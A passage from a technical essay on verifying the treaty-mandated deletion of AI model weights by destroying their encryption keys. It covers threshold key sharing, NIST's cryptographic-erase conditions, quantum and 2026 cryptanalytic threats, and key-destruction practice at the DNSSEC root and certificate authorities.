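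In their scheme, the sender stores each bit in a qubit in one of two ways. One way is used for the bits that hide the message, and the other for check bits scattered among them. The recipient doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the way that suits the check bits and sends back the results. If the check bits are right, the sender can conclude that the recipient has destroyed the other bits. A recipient that instead measured every qubit in the way that saves the message would get each check bit right only half the time, so with 20 check bits it would pass about once in a million attempts. After a valid deletion, the recipient can't read the message even if it later gets the decryption key. The scheme only requires equipment that prepares and measures single qubits, which laboratories can already do.

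This certifies the deletion of a ciphertext that the recipient never decrypted. A developer has held its weights as ordinary bits since training, and an HSM holds the wrapping key the same way. Encoding either as qubits later would leave the earlier copy in place.

*Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. Its decryption key is a quantum state that the holder can use repeatedly and then provably give up. Such a key would be attractive as a wrapping key, but it would need quantum memory that lasts as long as the model is in use, which nobody sells. Before giving up the key, the developer could also use it to unwrap every data key and save the results, which would take up 69 kilobytes for the 2,160 checkpoints in the earlier example.

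### Counting destroyed shares

The argument also applies to threshold sharing, but there it changes what a cheater has to copy. Under the *n* − *k* + 1 rule given earlier, destroying three shares in a 5-of-7 scheme permanently destroys the key, because the four surviving shares reveal nothing about it.

In a 7-of-7 scheme, destroying any one share is enough to delete the backup, so a rival government could hold one and destroy it itself. Participants in the ceremonies for the cryptocurrency Zcash relied on a similar property. But a high *k* also makes accidental deletion easier. A fire that destroys three shares deletes the backup in a 5-of-7 scheme, and losing one share is enough in a 7-of-7 scheme. The developer will therefore want a low *k* and the verifier a high one.

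Destroying only the minimum number of shares is a bad idea. Suppose each of the seven holders has an independent 10 percent chance of having secretly copied their share. If three holders destroy their shares and the other four keep theirs, one secret copy among the three is enough to rebuild the key, assuming the four cooperate. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If all seven destroy their shares, a cheater needs five secret copies, and the chance falls to about 0.02 percent. The second figure depends heavily on independence, and it would mean little if the developer had appointed all seven holders.

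Vanish failed because researchers copied pieces of its encryption keys before they disappeared. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009), in *Vanish*, encrypted messages and scattered shares of each key across a file-sharing network of about a million computers, which discarded old entries after several hours. Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, joined the network under many false identities and saved entries before they expired. They could recover the keys to more than 99 percent of messages, even though the shares had expired on schedule.

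The rule also assumes that nobody copied the whole key. In the usual scheme (Shamir, 1979), a dealer holds the whole key and computes the shares from it. If the dealer was a laptop, destroying all seven shares leaves any copy on the laptop intact. Any recovery drill that rebuilds the key creates the same risk. Holders can generate shares jointly so that the whole key never exists in one place, and can also use the key without assembling it, but this is much slower for an AES wrapping key than for the public-key systems where it is common. Having a witnessed HSM act as the dealer would be more practical.

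Replacement shares need to be counted separately from the originals. If the holders received new shares of the same key in the second year, the seven old shares may still be in safes, and any five of them would be enough to reconstruct the key.

### NIST's conditions for cryptographic erase

NIST's guidance on erasing data, Special Publication 800-88, is more encouraging than the theory, mainly because it addresses an easier question. Chandramouli and Hibbard completed its second revision in September 2025, replacing the 2014 edition. Their July 2025 draft defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort" and divides it into three grades, called clear, purge and destroy. Purging must defeat the best laboratory techniques, which they assume a nation-state can use, while leaving the storage potentially reusable.

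Cryptographic erase is a way of purging data. Cloud customers can't access the physical drives, so Chandramouli and Hibbard thought it might be the only viable option for cloud storage, and they advised organizations to understand their options before storing anything sensitive there. A developer with checkpoints spread over rented storage is in a similar position. NIST attaches several conditions to cryptographic erase, and the design meets some more easily than others.

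**Encryption must come before storage.** An organization should not rely on cryptographic erase if it stored sensitive data before turning on encryption, or if it doesn't know whether it did. This rule dates back to the 2014 edition. It makes physical sense because flash drives spread writes over spare cells, so encrypting a file later may leave the old plaintext in cells the owner can't address. For a model, that plaintext could be an unencrypted checkpoint from the first week of training. Because not knowing counts as a failure, the rule is hard for a developer with poor records to meet, and it greatly affects when a treaty would need to begin.

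**Every copy of the key must be destroyed.** This includes wrapping keys, according to BitRaser's *nist 800 88 r2 media sanitization guidelines*, a summary by a seller of erasure software. The two-layer design already requires destroying wrapping keys and any data key that someone saved in plaintext.

**Backed-up and escrowed keys call for caution.** The 2014 edition advised against trusting cryptographic erase on a device whose keys had copies elsewhere, unless the organization was highly confident about where those copies were and who managed them. BitRaser reports a similar caution in the new edition. The list of changes in NIST (2025) says the revision clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". That weak endorsement matters here because the design always keeps its keys outside the drives that hold the weights. NIST's simplest case is a self-encrypting drive,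 which creates its own key and erases it on command. This design instead has a fleet of HSMs, a vault backup and seven shareholders, so the inventory kept since the creation ceremony would have to show where every copy was and who managed it.

**The erasure itself must follow a recognized method.** NIST points to zeroization under ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard that FIPS 140-3 builds on, so a certified HSM's ordinary erase function should meet this condition.

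Witnesses who also want to see the hardware destroyed should probably ask for it to be melted or incinerated rather than shredded. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft recommends against shredding and pulverizing storage media for anything but the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense. A square millimeter of modern flash memory can hold more than ten billion bits, so a tiny fragment could still contain a whole 256-bit key.

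A developer could meet all these conditions and still not convince a rival. NIST wrote them to give organizations confidence that their own data is protected. The draft's sample certificate of sanitization is a form that the organization fills in about itself. NIST also acknowledges in the draft that using a drive's built-in erase commands means trusting the vendor to have implemented them properly. The conditions are best read as a list of what could go wrong even when the owner is honest. A suspicious outsider would need separate evidence that each one was met.

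### Whether the surviving ciphertext stays unreadable

Crypto-shredding leaves the ciphertext in existence, and the ciphertext still determines the weights, because only one of the 2^256 possible keys would decrypt it into a working model. Only the effort of finding that key keeps an adversary from the weights. Recovery that is "infeasible for a given level of effort" today may therefore become feasible later, which is not true of a melted drive.

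The deletion may not have to last forever. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, matching a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years. One H100 could do that in roughly a day at the speed the draft treaty assumes, so breaking the old ciphertext would be pointless. But a treaty that successfully restricted research on algorithms would slow that trend, and the deleted weights would stay sensitive for longer.

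AES-256 looks safe over any such period. The best general quantum attack, Grover's 1996 search algorithm, finds the right key among *N* in about √*N* steps. For AES-256, that is about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38. A quantum computer that could take a billion steps a second, far beyond any existing machine, would need about 10^22 years. A million of them working in parallel would finish only a thousand times sooner.

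AES-128 has a much smaller safety margin. The same imaginary computer would need about 600 years to break it, and a million of them working in parallel would need about seven months. AES-256 uses 14 rounds of scrambling against 10 for AES-128, so encrypting with it takes roughly 40 percent more work. That seems worth it for a file that has to stay unreadable after its owner can no longer re-encrypt it.

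These figures assume that the keys are truly random. A 256-bit key from a generator with only 2^40 possible starting states is only as strong as a 40-bit key, and an ordinary computer testing a billion keys a second would find it in under 20 minutes. The ceremony protects the wrapping key from a rigged generator by mixing in values from several parties, but data keys need the same protection. One way is to derive each data key from a second secret that the parties generate in the same way, and to destroy that secret along with *WK*.

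Public-key encryption is the weaker part of the design. When an HSM sends a data key to an approved machine, it encrypts the data key under a public key that the machine has just generated. Amazon's service for its protected areas has used RSA for this step. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a related problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems using an algorithm that Shor published in 1994, which would make these systems useless. Grover's algorithm only halves the effective length of an AES key.

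An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and wait for a way to read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post on computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog, explains that this worries the NSA because some of its information must stay secret for 75 years or more. An eavesdropper usually has to tap somebody else's network, but here the developer owns the network. It could quietly record every delivery of a data key, let the witnesses destroy every HSM, and years later recover the data keys from the recordings. It could then decrypt the model without breaking AES-256.

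Deleting the machines' temporary private keys after each delivery, as good systems do, stops anyone from stealing those keys later. It doesn't help if someone breaks the public-key encryption, because they can then work out the private key from the recorded public key.

### The cryptanalytic findings of late 2026

Several results from the second half of 2026, most of them from AI systems, bear on different parts of the design. AES has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack reaches 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 and needs the encryptions of 2^105 blocks that the attacker chooses. A 14 TB checkpoint contains fewer than 2^40 blocks. After the ceremony, nobody can encrypt anything under the destroyed key, so an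 attacker couldn't obtain the encryptions the attack needs.

In October, OpenAI claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Finding an AES key can be turned into such a puzzle, but the new algorithm would not speed up the search. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

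The November result concerns lattice cryptography, the basis of two of NIST's replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures). Both use structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes them efficient. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm beats earlier attacks only when a quantity called the degree is extremely large, while the standardized systems use degrees of 256 to 1,024.

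An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reviewed the work. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, compared with 2^128 steps for a quantum search for an AES-256 key. Older attacks on the two standards need far fewer operations than the new one but are still highly impractical. The panel expects the new attack to improve, but it is unclear whether it will ever need fewer operations than the older ones at the sizes in use. NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

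The discovery that US agencies announced on December 2 may matter more, but little about it is public. AI companies had told the government about findings that affect some cryptography now in use, though the agencies did not consider the findings an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and separate from the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Neither government named the algorithms. NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice results, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

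In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's list of algorithms to find and replace that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The list includes most elliptic curves but exempts the larger P-384 and P-521, and it omits RSA. SMBlog draws a similar conclusion about the curves and takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that factoring is still hard. But Soghoian quotes the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, as advising people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. If Valsorda is right, a developer that had recorded deliveries of data keys under a 256-bit curve might be able to recover those keys without waiting for a quantum computer.

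| Finding | Part of the design it touches | Consequence for a deleted model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reduced AES-128 (July) | Encryption of weights and wrapping of data keys | None with AES-256 |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | In principle, any cipher | None at sizes a computer can store |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices (November) | Delivery of data keys by ML-KEM, signatures by ML-DSA | None yet, but recorded deliveries would be at risk if the attack improved enormously |
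| Undisclosed discovery (December) | Probably key delivery and signatures that use 256-bit curves | Recorded deliveries might reveal data keys |

Signatures are less of a worry than deliveries, because signatures mostly need to stay secure only until the ceremony. Someone who could forge an attestation while the keys existed could pose as an approved machine and obtain a data key. Once the keys are gone, a forged attestation can't obtain one, although it could confuse a later dispute about what happened. The developer can also replace a weak signature system partway through, but no upgrade can protect the confidentiality of a delivery that someone has already recorded. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends designing systems so that owners can swap algorithms quickly, which is sensible in general but would not protect those recordings.

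Its other advice, to choose the highest security level available and to combine systems that rest on different mathematics, fits the design better. An attacker has to break both systems in such a hybrid to read the key. The most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve, so if the curve has been broken, only ML-KEM protects the key. A system based on unstructured lattices, such as FrodoKEM, would be a better partner for ML-KEM, since Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for such systems. FrodoKEM's messages are about 20 kilobytes at its highest security level, which is a nuisance for a website with millions of visitors but hardly matters for an HSM sending a 32-byte key to a machine that is about to load two terabytes of weights.

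## Key destruction at the DNSSEC root

The last step of the design, destroying an important key in front of witnesses, already happens at the top of the internet's domain name system (DNS). The DNS turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The original version could not detect forged answers, so engineers added digital signatures in a set of extensions called DNSSEC. The owner of a signing key signs with its private half, and anyone can check the signature with its public half.

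The signatures form a chain. The owner of example.org signs the site's records, the .org registry signs a hash of the owner's key, and the root zone, the master list of top-level domains, contains a signed hash of .org's key. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, signs its contents with a key that is itself signed with the root key signing key (KSK). Software that checks DNSSEC has to know the public half of the KSK in advance. IETF's *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* calls such a starting point a trust anchor, which is trusted for reasons outside the protocol. Anyone with the private half of the KSK could sign a false root zone, and then false answers for any name, so people need some assurance about who can use it.

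ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, holds the KSK through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers. The affiliate publishes its documents under the name of its function, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Between June 2010 and August 2026, it held 62 public key ceremonies, about four a year. At a normal ceremony, it signs Verisign's keys for the following quarter and puts everything back in the safe.

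### Seven people and two buildings

The private key is kept in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Staff lock the HSMs away between ceremonies. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to use the key. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both staff members, enter the safe room together. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and another opens the safe that holds the credentials for activating them. The second safe contains deposit boxes, and three of seven outsiders, called crypto officers, must each unlock one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.

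ICANN puts the chance of a dishonest group being able to reach the key at less than one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of the people involved are dishonest. That figure is easy to reproduce. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38 percent. If two people are eligible for each of the four staff positions, the chance that at least one of a given pair is dishonest is 9.75 percent. Multiplying these gives

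0.0038 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in three million. But this treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. If the employer itself wanted to cheat and its staff obeyed, the four staff factors would each become 1, and only the officers would stand in the way. The chance would rise to 0.38 percent, or about one in 270. A treaty would be dealing with that second case, because there the organization is the suspect.

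When the operator creates a KSK, it also exports encrypted backups onto two smartcards per site or, with its newer equipment, two backup HSMs per site. Each site has two working HSMs as well, so there are eight copies to track across the two sites. The smartcards are encrypted with a storage master key, which is split into shares held by seven outsiders, and any five shares can reconstruct it. IANA requires the shareholders to prove once a year that they still have their shares. This check can detect a lost share, but not whether someone has copied one.

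This arrangement is looser than the non-extractable wrapping key described earlier, since the KSK may leave its HSM in encrypted form. IANA's transport rules partly make up for that. Couriers carry the backups in sealed, numbered bags, and if anyone loses track of a bag on the way, the operator must treat the key inside as compromised and never use it. The operator also can't put a new key into service until every backup has reached its safe. Losing a bag at that stage does little harm, because the operator can generate another key. A developer could follow the same rule before encrypting its first checkpoint, but not after training had begun.

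The HSMs must meet Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard or Level 3 of its replacement, FIPS 140-3. IANA added the second option in 2024 to allow a new make of HSM. Level 3 is probably adequate for a device that is usually kept in a guarded safe.

### What the written procedure requires

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out how to destroy a key that has gone out of use. The edition is no longer current. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a revision from March 2024, the month in which the operator rewrote its policy to cover the new HSMs. In the 2022 edition, the ceremony script must include six steps:

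1. Activate the HSM.
2. Delete the key from it.
3. Verify that the HSM no longer contains the key.
4. Make new backups that contain only current keys, if necessary.
5. Destroy any backups that contain the expired key.
6. Deactivate the HSM.

The first step requires three crypto officers, so the operator is not supposed to delete a key without outsiders in the room. The fourth step is needed because one backup can hold several keys, so destroying the old backups without replacing them would put the current key at risk. Staff repeat the procedure at the other site, not necessarily on the same day.

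The third and fifth steps give witnesses different kinds of evidence. To verify that the key is absent, somebody queries the HSM, so the result is only as reliable as the device. Witnesses can see a smartcard being destroyed, but this shows nothing about cards that nobody brought to the ceremony. They can use the serial numbers on the sealed bags to check the cards in front of them against the record of the ceremony that created the key.

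The six steps leave the storage master key intact. Recovery shareholders need not attend a key's removal, because their shares must continue to protect the successor key. As a result, any HSM holding the same master key could still read a forgotten smartcard containing the old key. This would be a serious weakness for model weights, but a developer could avoid it by encrypting the backups of each wrapping key under a separate backup key and destroying both keys together. Any missed backup would then be useless, as stray copies of the weights would be, because the key needed to decrypt it would be gone.

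IANA has a separate procedure for retiring a whole HSM. Staff zeroize the device, set off its tamper response, and check that it has reset. Physically destroying it afterward is optional. The stated aim is to ensure "with reasonable certainty" that the private keys are gone. The current policy similarly states that the method for deleting keys "reasonably ensures" that nothing remains from which someone could reconstruct them.

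That wording is appropriate because, as the argument about the copied memory card showed, no procedure carried out on the day of destruction could justify a stronger claim. It also leaves open who has to find the certainty reasonable. At the root, the operator, its auditors and anyone who watches the video decide. A rival government would want to set its own standard before the key was created.

### Deleting the 2010 key

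The operator has completed this procedure for one retired root key, which witnesses had followed from the start. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 1* records the key's generation in Culpeper on 16 June 2010, with an annotated script and film from three cameras. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 2* records its import at El Segundo on 12 July. The key signed for more than eight years, until its successor took over in October 2018.

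Before deleting the old key, the operator revoked it by publishing it in the root zone on 11 January 2019 with a flag that signals software to stop trusting it. The operator had to sign this notice with the old key, so it couldn't have destroyed the key before then. It removed the key from the root zone on 22 March.

The first deletion took place in Culpeper on 16 May 2019, in a ceremony scheduled to last six hours. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 37*, the objectives were to sign the next quarter's keys, delete the 2010 key, destroy the HSMs from 2010 and introduce a new one. The second deletion took place in El Segundo on 14 August. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 38* states that the operator was to delete the key, destroy HSMs 1 and 2 and introduce a device called 5W.

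The public record of the El Segundo ceremony is unusually full. IANA streamed the ceremony live and then posted the planned script, a copy with notes made during the ceremony, about 7.6 gigabytes of video from three audit cameras, the logs from the HSM and the signing computer, and that computer's operating system with its hash. Someone who wasn't there can compare the video with the script line by line. This is much more than NIST's certificate of sanitization includes.

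For the 90 days between the two ceremonies, the key no longer existed in Virginia but was still intact in California. This was not a concern, because the operator had held the key at both sites for nine years and could have misused it at any time. If the key had protected a model, however, the model would not have been deleted until August, and the developer would have had three months to change its mind. Destroying both copies on the same day, with witnesses at each site, would add a modest expense.

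The devices and the key were also destroyed at different times. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 26* lists the zeroization of El Segundo's HSMs 1 and 2 for 11 August 2016, three years before their physical destruction. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 39* schedules the destruction of Culpeper's HSM 3 for 14 November 2019, six months after that site deleted the key. Between erasure and destruction, an observer has to trust that the erase command worked and that the safe kept the device secure. Both are probably reliable, but a rival government would want the device destroyed as soon as the key was erased.

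One argument for keeping the 2010 key was that it could help devices that had missed the changeover. A router stored in a warehouse since before then would trust only the old key and couldn't check anything signed by the new one. If the operator still had the old key, it could sign a message vouching for the new one, and the router could start trusting the new key without its owner's help. But a thief with the old key could make the same router accept a false successor. Both the usefulness of keeping the key and the harm it could do if stolen depend on how many devices still trust it.

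IANA's policy forbids archiving the private key, and its objectives include destroying every instance of a key at the end of its life. The operator could still help the stranded router by signing one message that vouches for the successor key, publishing it, and then destroying the old key. The signature can be verified after the private key is gone, though the operator would need an exception to its own rules, which limit root signatures to 21 days. No such compromise exists for a key that protects a model, because any further use of the key involves decrypting the weights.

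### The device destructions of 2026 and the current rollover

The HSMs that the operator introduced at the two deletion ceremonies were themselves retired in 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* lists the destruction of devices 5E and 6E in Culpeper on 30 April. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* lists the destruction of 5W and 6W in El Segundo on 12 August, nearly seven years after 5W arrived.

IANA posted certificates of "critical component destruction" for all four devices, one each for the two in Culpeper and a joint one for the two in El Segundo. Such a certificate is evidence that someone destroyed the critical parts of a particular device, but not that the device held the only copy of its keys. Destroying these four devices did not delete any key, because the keys also existed elsewhere. The root key created in 2016, which IANA calls KSK-2017, was still being used to sign the root zone on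 both dates, and the operator used another HSM at each ceremony.

That is proper for an organization replacing old equipment. But the same film and certificates could accompany a misleading claim that a model's weights had been deleted, if the developer had left a fifth HSM off its inventory and that HSM still held the wrapping key.

The filenames of the Culpeper certificates are dated 1 May, the day after the ceremony. That may only be when someone scanned them, but a hostile verifier would ask where the parts were kept overnight.

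The operator is now partway through retiring KSK-2017. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates of both retirements, apart from the deletions, and they follow the same calendar eight years apart:

| Event | 2010 key | 2017 key |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 16 June 2010 | 27 October 2016 |
| Began signing | 15 July 2010 | 11 October 2018 |
| Stopped signing | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
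| Revoked | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Removed from the root zone | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |
| Deleted in Culpeper | 16 May 2019 | Not on the schedule |
| Deleted in El Segundo | 14 August 2019 | Not on the schedule |

If the operator repeats what it did in 2019, it will delete the 2017 key at one site in the spring of 2027 and at the other in the summer. It has a practical reason to wait at least until it revokes that key, because until then it can still reverse the changeover if the new key causes trouble. At the August ceremony, it prepared signatures both for going ahead and for reversing the changeover.

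The operator generated the new key, KSK-2024, in April 2024. It had generated another key in April 2023 but dropped it. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* connects that decision with the HSMs that protected the earlier key, and ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the manufacturer had stopped making them. ICANN chose a Thales Luna model as the replacement and planned the change of key around it.

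IANA describes the 2023 key as "abandoned" and the 2010 key as "retired". Neither label indicates whether the key was destroyed, and the list of keys gives no destruction date even for the 2010 key, so readers have to search the ceremony pages for it. An inventory meant to convince a rival would need that date for every key ever generated, including any that the developer never used, because an unused wrapping key would be easy to overlook and convenient for encrypting a spare copy of the weights.

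ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace RSA at the root with ECDSA, a signature system based on elliptic curves. The change would start with a new key in 2027 and end when the old key is decommissioned in 2030. ICANN published the proposal early in the year, well before December's warnings about some of the cryptography now in use. It may have to reconsider the choice of ECDSA, which it can do because a signing key is replaceable.

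### Signing keys and decryption keys

If a root key leaks, the operator can announce a new one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers both the theft and the loss of a key. After an emergency change, some devices would stop working until their owners updated them, but the stolen key would be nearly useless. By contrast, replacing a stolen wrapping key doesn't help once the thief has used it to decrypt model weights, because encrypting the developer's copies under a new key doesn't affect the thief's copy.

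A thief who had kept a secret copy of the 2010 key could do little with it today, because software that saw the revocation notice no longer trusts the key. The thief would have to find devices that missed the changeover, intercept their traffic, and feed them a false root zone. By contrast, a retained copy of a weight key still decrypts the model after the destruction ceremony, and it loses value only as other people learn to train equally good models.

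Forgery also leaves evidence. A thief who exploits a signing key has to send somebody a signature, and the victim can save and publish the false answer, which only the holder of the private key could have made. An attack on a single target might well go unnoticed for a time, but every use carries this risk. Decrypting a file, by contrast, produces nothing that anyone else has to see. A developer could do it on a machine with no network connection, and outsiders could at most notice later that the developer seemed to have a better model than it should.

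The two kinds of key also differ in whether their outputs expire. Outside of disaster recovery, IANA allows root signatures to last no more than 21 days and to expire no more than 180 days after signing. Everything a root key signed has therefore expired within about six months of the last ceremony at which it was used. A data key that an HSM has unwrapped never expires. Witnesses therefore need to know everything a wrapping key has ever been used for as well as who has it now, while for a signing key it is enough to know who has it now. This is why the design logs every release of a data key.

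Perhaps the largest practical difference is how often the key is needed. The root's HSMs come out of the safe four times a year for around five hours each time, so about 20 hours of film cover a year's use. For the rest of the year, witnesses only need to know that the safe stayed shut. A wrapping key has to be available whenever a machine loads the model or saves a checkpoint, which could be many times a day, and flying in three officers each time would be impractical. Its HSM would have to stay switched on and connected, with software approving or rejecting requests. The root's record is therefore much better evidence for the design's ceremonies than for its ability to protect the key in the years between them.

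Checkpoints that a developer only wants to archive are an exception. The training system could encrypt each data key with a public key whose private half stays in a safe. The developer could then save checkpoints without opening the safe, and would hold a ceremony only on the rare occasions when it wanted one back. This is an inference from the root's practice, and its drawback is that it relies on public-key encryption, the weaker part of the design. The training machines would also still handle the data keys and the weights in plaintext.

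### An operator that wants to be believed

ICANN gains nothing from secretly keeping an old root key, because a new key does the same job and ICANN's standing depends on people trusting the process. A developer that destroys a wrapping key loses a model that it may have spent heavily to train and that its government may regard as a strategic asset. The root's procedures are designed mainly to guard against thieves, corrupt employees and honest mistakes, and several of them would be weak against the organization that runs the building.

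An operator willing to break its own rules could open three deposit boxes and use the smartcards inside to activate an HSM with no crypto officer present. The officers take home the keys to their boxes, but the boxes and cards stay in the operator's safe. IANA has a procedure for forcing a box open when an officer's key is unavailable, and its published policy is to set every card's PIN to 11223344.

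The officers would probably find out if a lock were forced, because the lock would need replacing and the cards are in tamper-evident bags. This is a sensible balance for the root, since it prevents undetected misuse, lets the operator keep working if an officer is ill or dies, and leaves the option of changing the key in an emergency. With a wrapping key, however, the officers would discover only at the next ceremony that someone had been able to unwrap every data key months before.

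According to CircleID, the pandemic meant that remote attendance had to replace in-person ceremonies in 2021, and normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. The aim was to keep the root zone working, and it did. A rival government that had agreed to rely on having its own officers in the room would have had to accept a video link or see the model go out of service.

The operator also writes the rules. A committee of people from ICANN and its affiliate maintains the practice statement and decides which amendments are important enough to announce in advance. If something goes wrong during a ceremony, the administrator consults the internal witness, who is also a staff member, and then decides alone what to do. Outside witnesses can refuse to attest that the ceremony followed the script, but their role doesn't allow them to stop the ceremony.

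At the DNSSEC root, the closest case to destroying a key on someone else's demand is a change of operator. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) requires an outgoing operator to destroy the private half of the previous trust anchor once ICANN has confirmed that the successor's systems work. The outgoing operator may be on bad terms with the organization requiring the destruction, but it has little temptation to keep the old key because by then the DNS has moved to a new one.

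A treaty could use the same ceremonies but change who controls them. The rival's officers could keep their smartcards outside the developer's building, with PINs that only they know. The threshold would have to exceed the number of officers the developer appoints, so that the developer can't act alone. If it appoints three of the seven, the threshold would have to be at least four. Changes to the script should require both sides' consent, and either side should be able to halt the ceremony with the HSMs sealed and on camera. These changes would make the system slower and more fragile than ICANN would tolerate, and a wrapping key would still have to be kept online.

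Nobody is known to have tried to cheat at the DNSSEC root, so its long record doesn't show whether such a system would catch cheating. The public record also can't show whether a copy of the 2010 key survives. Anyone who had a copy would have little reason to use it, so the absence of forged signatures since 2019 would be expected whether or not a copy exists.

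## Key destruction at certificate authorities and in cryptocurrency ceremonies

Certificate authorities (CAs) hold keys about as sensitive as the DNSSEC root's, but other organizations write many of the rules they follow. A CA vouches for websites by signing certificates, each of which states that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents its certificate, and the browser accepts it if the signature traces back to one of the root keys on a built-in list. CAs keep their root keys offline and use them mainly to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which in turn sign customers' certificates. Anyone with the private half of a root key could impersonate almost any website.

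Browser makers control those lists, which they call root stores. If Mozilla or Google drops a CA from its list, the CA's certificates lose much of their value, so CAs accept conditions they wouldn't choose for themselves. In this respect, CAs are a better model for a treaty than the DNSSEC root, whose operator writes its own procedures.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which CAs and browser makers negotiate together, set the minimum rules. They require every CA to hire an independent auditor that is licensed or accredited for the audit scheme it uses and normally carries at least $1 million of liability insurance. But the CA chooses and pays the auditor, and passing an audit doesn't guarantee that a CA is secure. The Dutch CA DigiNotar had passed its audits before attackers broke in during 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates.

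### Witnesses when a key is created or moved

To create a root key, a CA must write a script and follow it. The CA must either have an auditor watch the whole process or film it, and the auditor must then report whether the CA followed the script and protected the key. The same rules apply to an intermediate key that a different organization will operate. For a CA's own intermediate keys, the CA/Browser Forum only recommends a script and either a witness or a film, although CAs use those keys for most daily signing.

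Browser makers won't consider a new root without this evidence. Mozilla asks for a report from an auditor who witnessed the ceremony, proof that the key is no more than five years old, and continuous audits since its creation. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has similar conditions. If a CA created the key on one day and the root certificate on another, Google also wants an auditor's evidence that the CA protected the key in between.

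That interval can last for years. During a debate on Mozilla's rules, Wilson (2020) noted in *Policy 2.7.1* that a CA might generate thousands of keys at once and assign only a few of them later. Mozilla calls the unassigned keys "parked keys". Since 2025 it has required auditors to identify each one every year by a hash of its public key and to account for its protection.

A developer could adopt this rule for spare wrapping keys, which would be easy to leave off an inventory. A wrapping key has no public half, but an HSM could encrypt a fixed test message under each key it creates and publish the result. Payment companies already identify their secret keys in a similar way. The witnesses would then have a fingerprint for every key, including keys the developer never used, and could check each one off as it was destroyed. This application to model weights is an inference.

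When a root key changes hands and its hardware moves to another site, Mozilla also requires auditors to witness the transfer ceremony and someone to film it. An auditor must inspect the old site before the move and confirm afterward that the key stayed secure during the move.

The rules for destroying a key are much less detailed. The "Destroying Private Keys" section of the CA/Browser Forum's document is empty. Mozilla forbids CAs to leave sections blank in their own practice documents, so each CA must either describe a method of its choice under that heading or write "No Stipulation", which means that the document imposes no requirement.

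### When the audits may stop

Audits of a root key must run without a gap from its creation, but they can end even if no auditor has reported the key's destruction. The rules differ on when the audits can end. The table includes CCADB (2026), the policy of a database that several root stores share.

| Rules | Coverage begins | Coverage may end |
|---|---|---|
| CA/Browser Forum | When the CA begins issuing certificates | When it stops issuing them |
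| Mozilla | When the CA generates the key | When the public key "is no longer trusted by Mozilla's root store" |
| Google | When the CA generates the key | When the key "has been destroyed or is no longer included in the Chrome Root Store" |
| CCADB | In the audit period when the CA issued the certificate | One audit statement after revocation, expiry or "key destruction (observed and reported by a Qualified Auditor)" |

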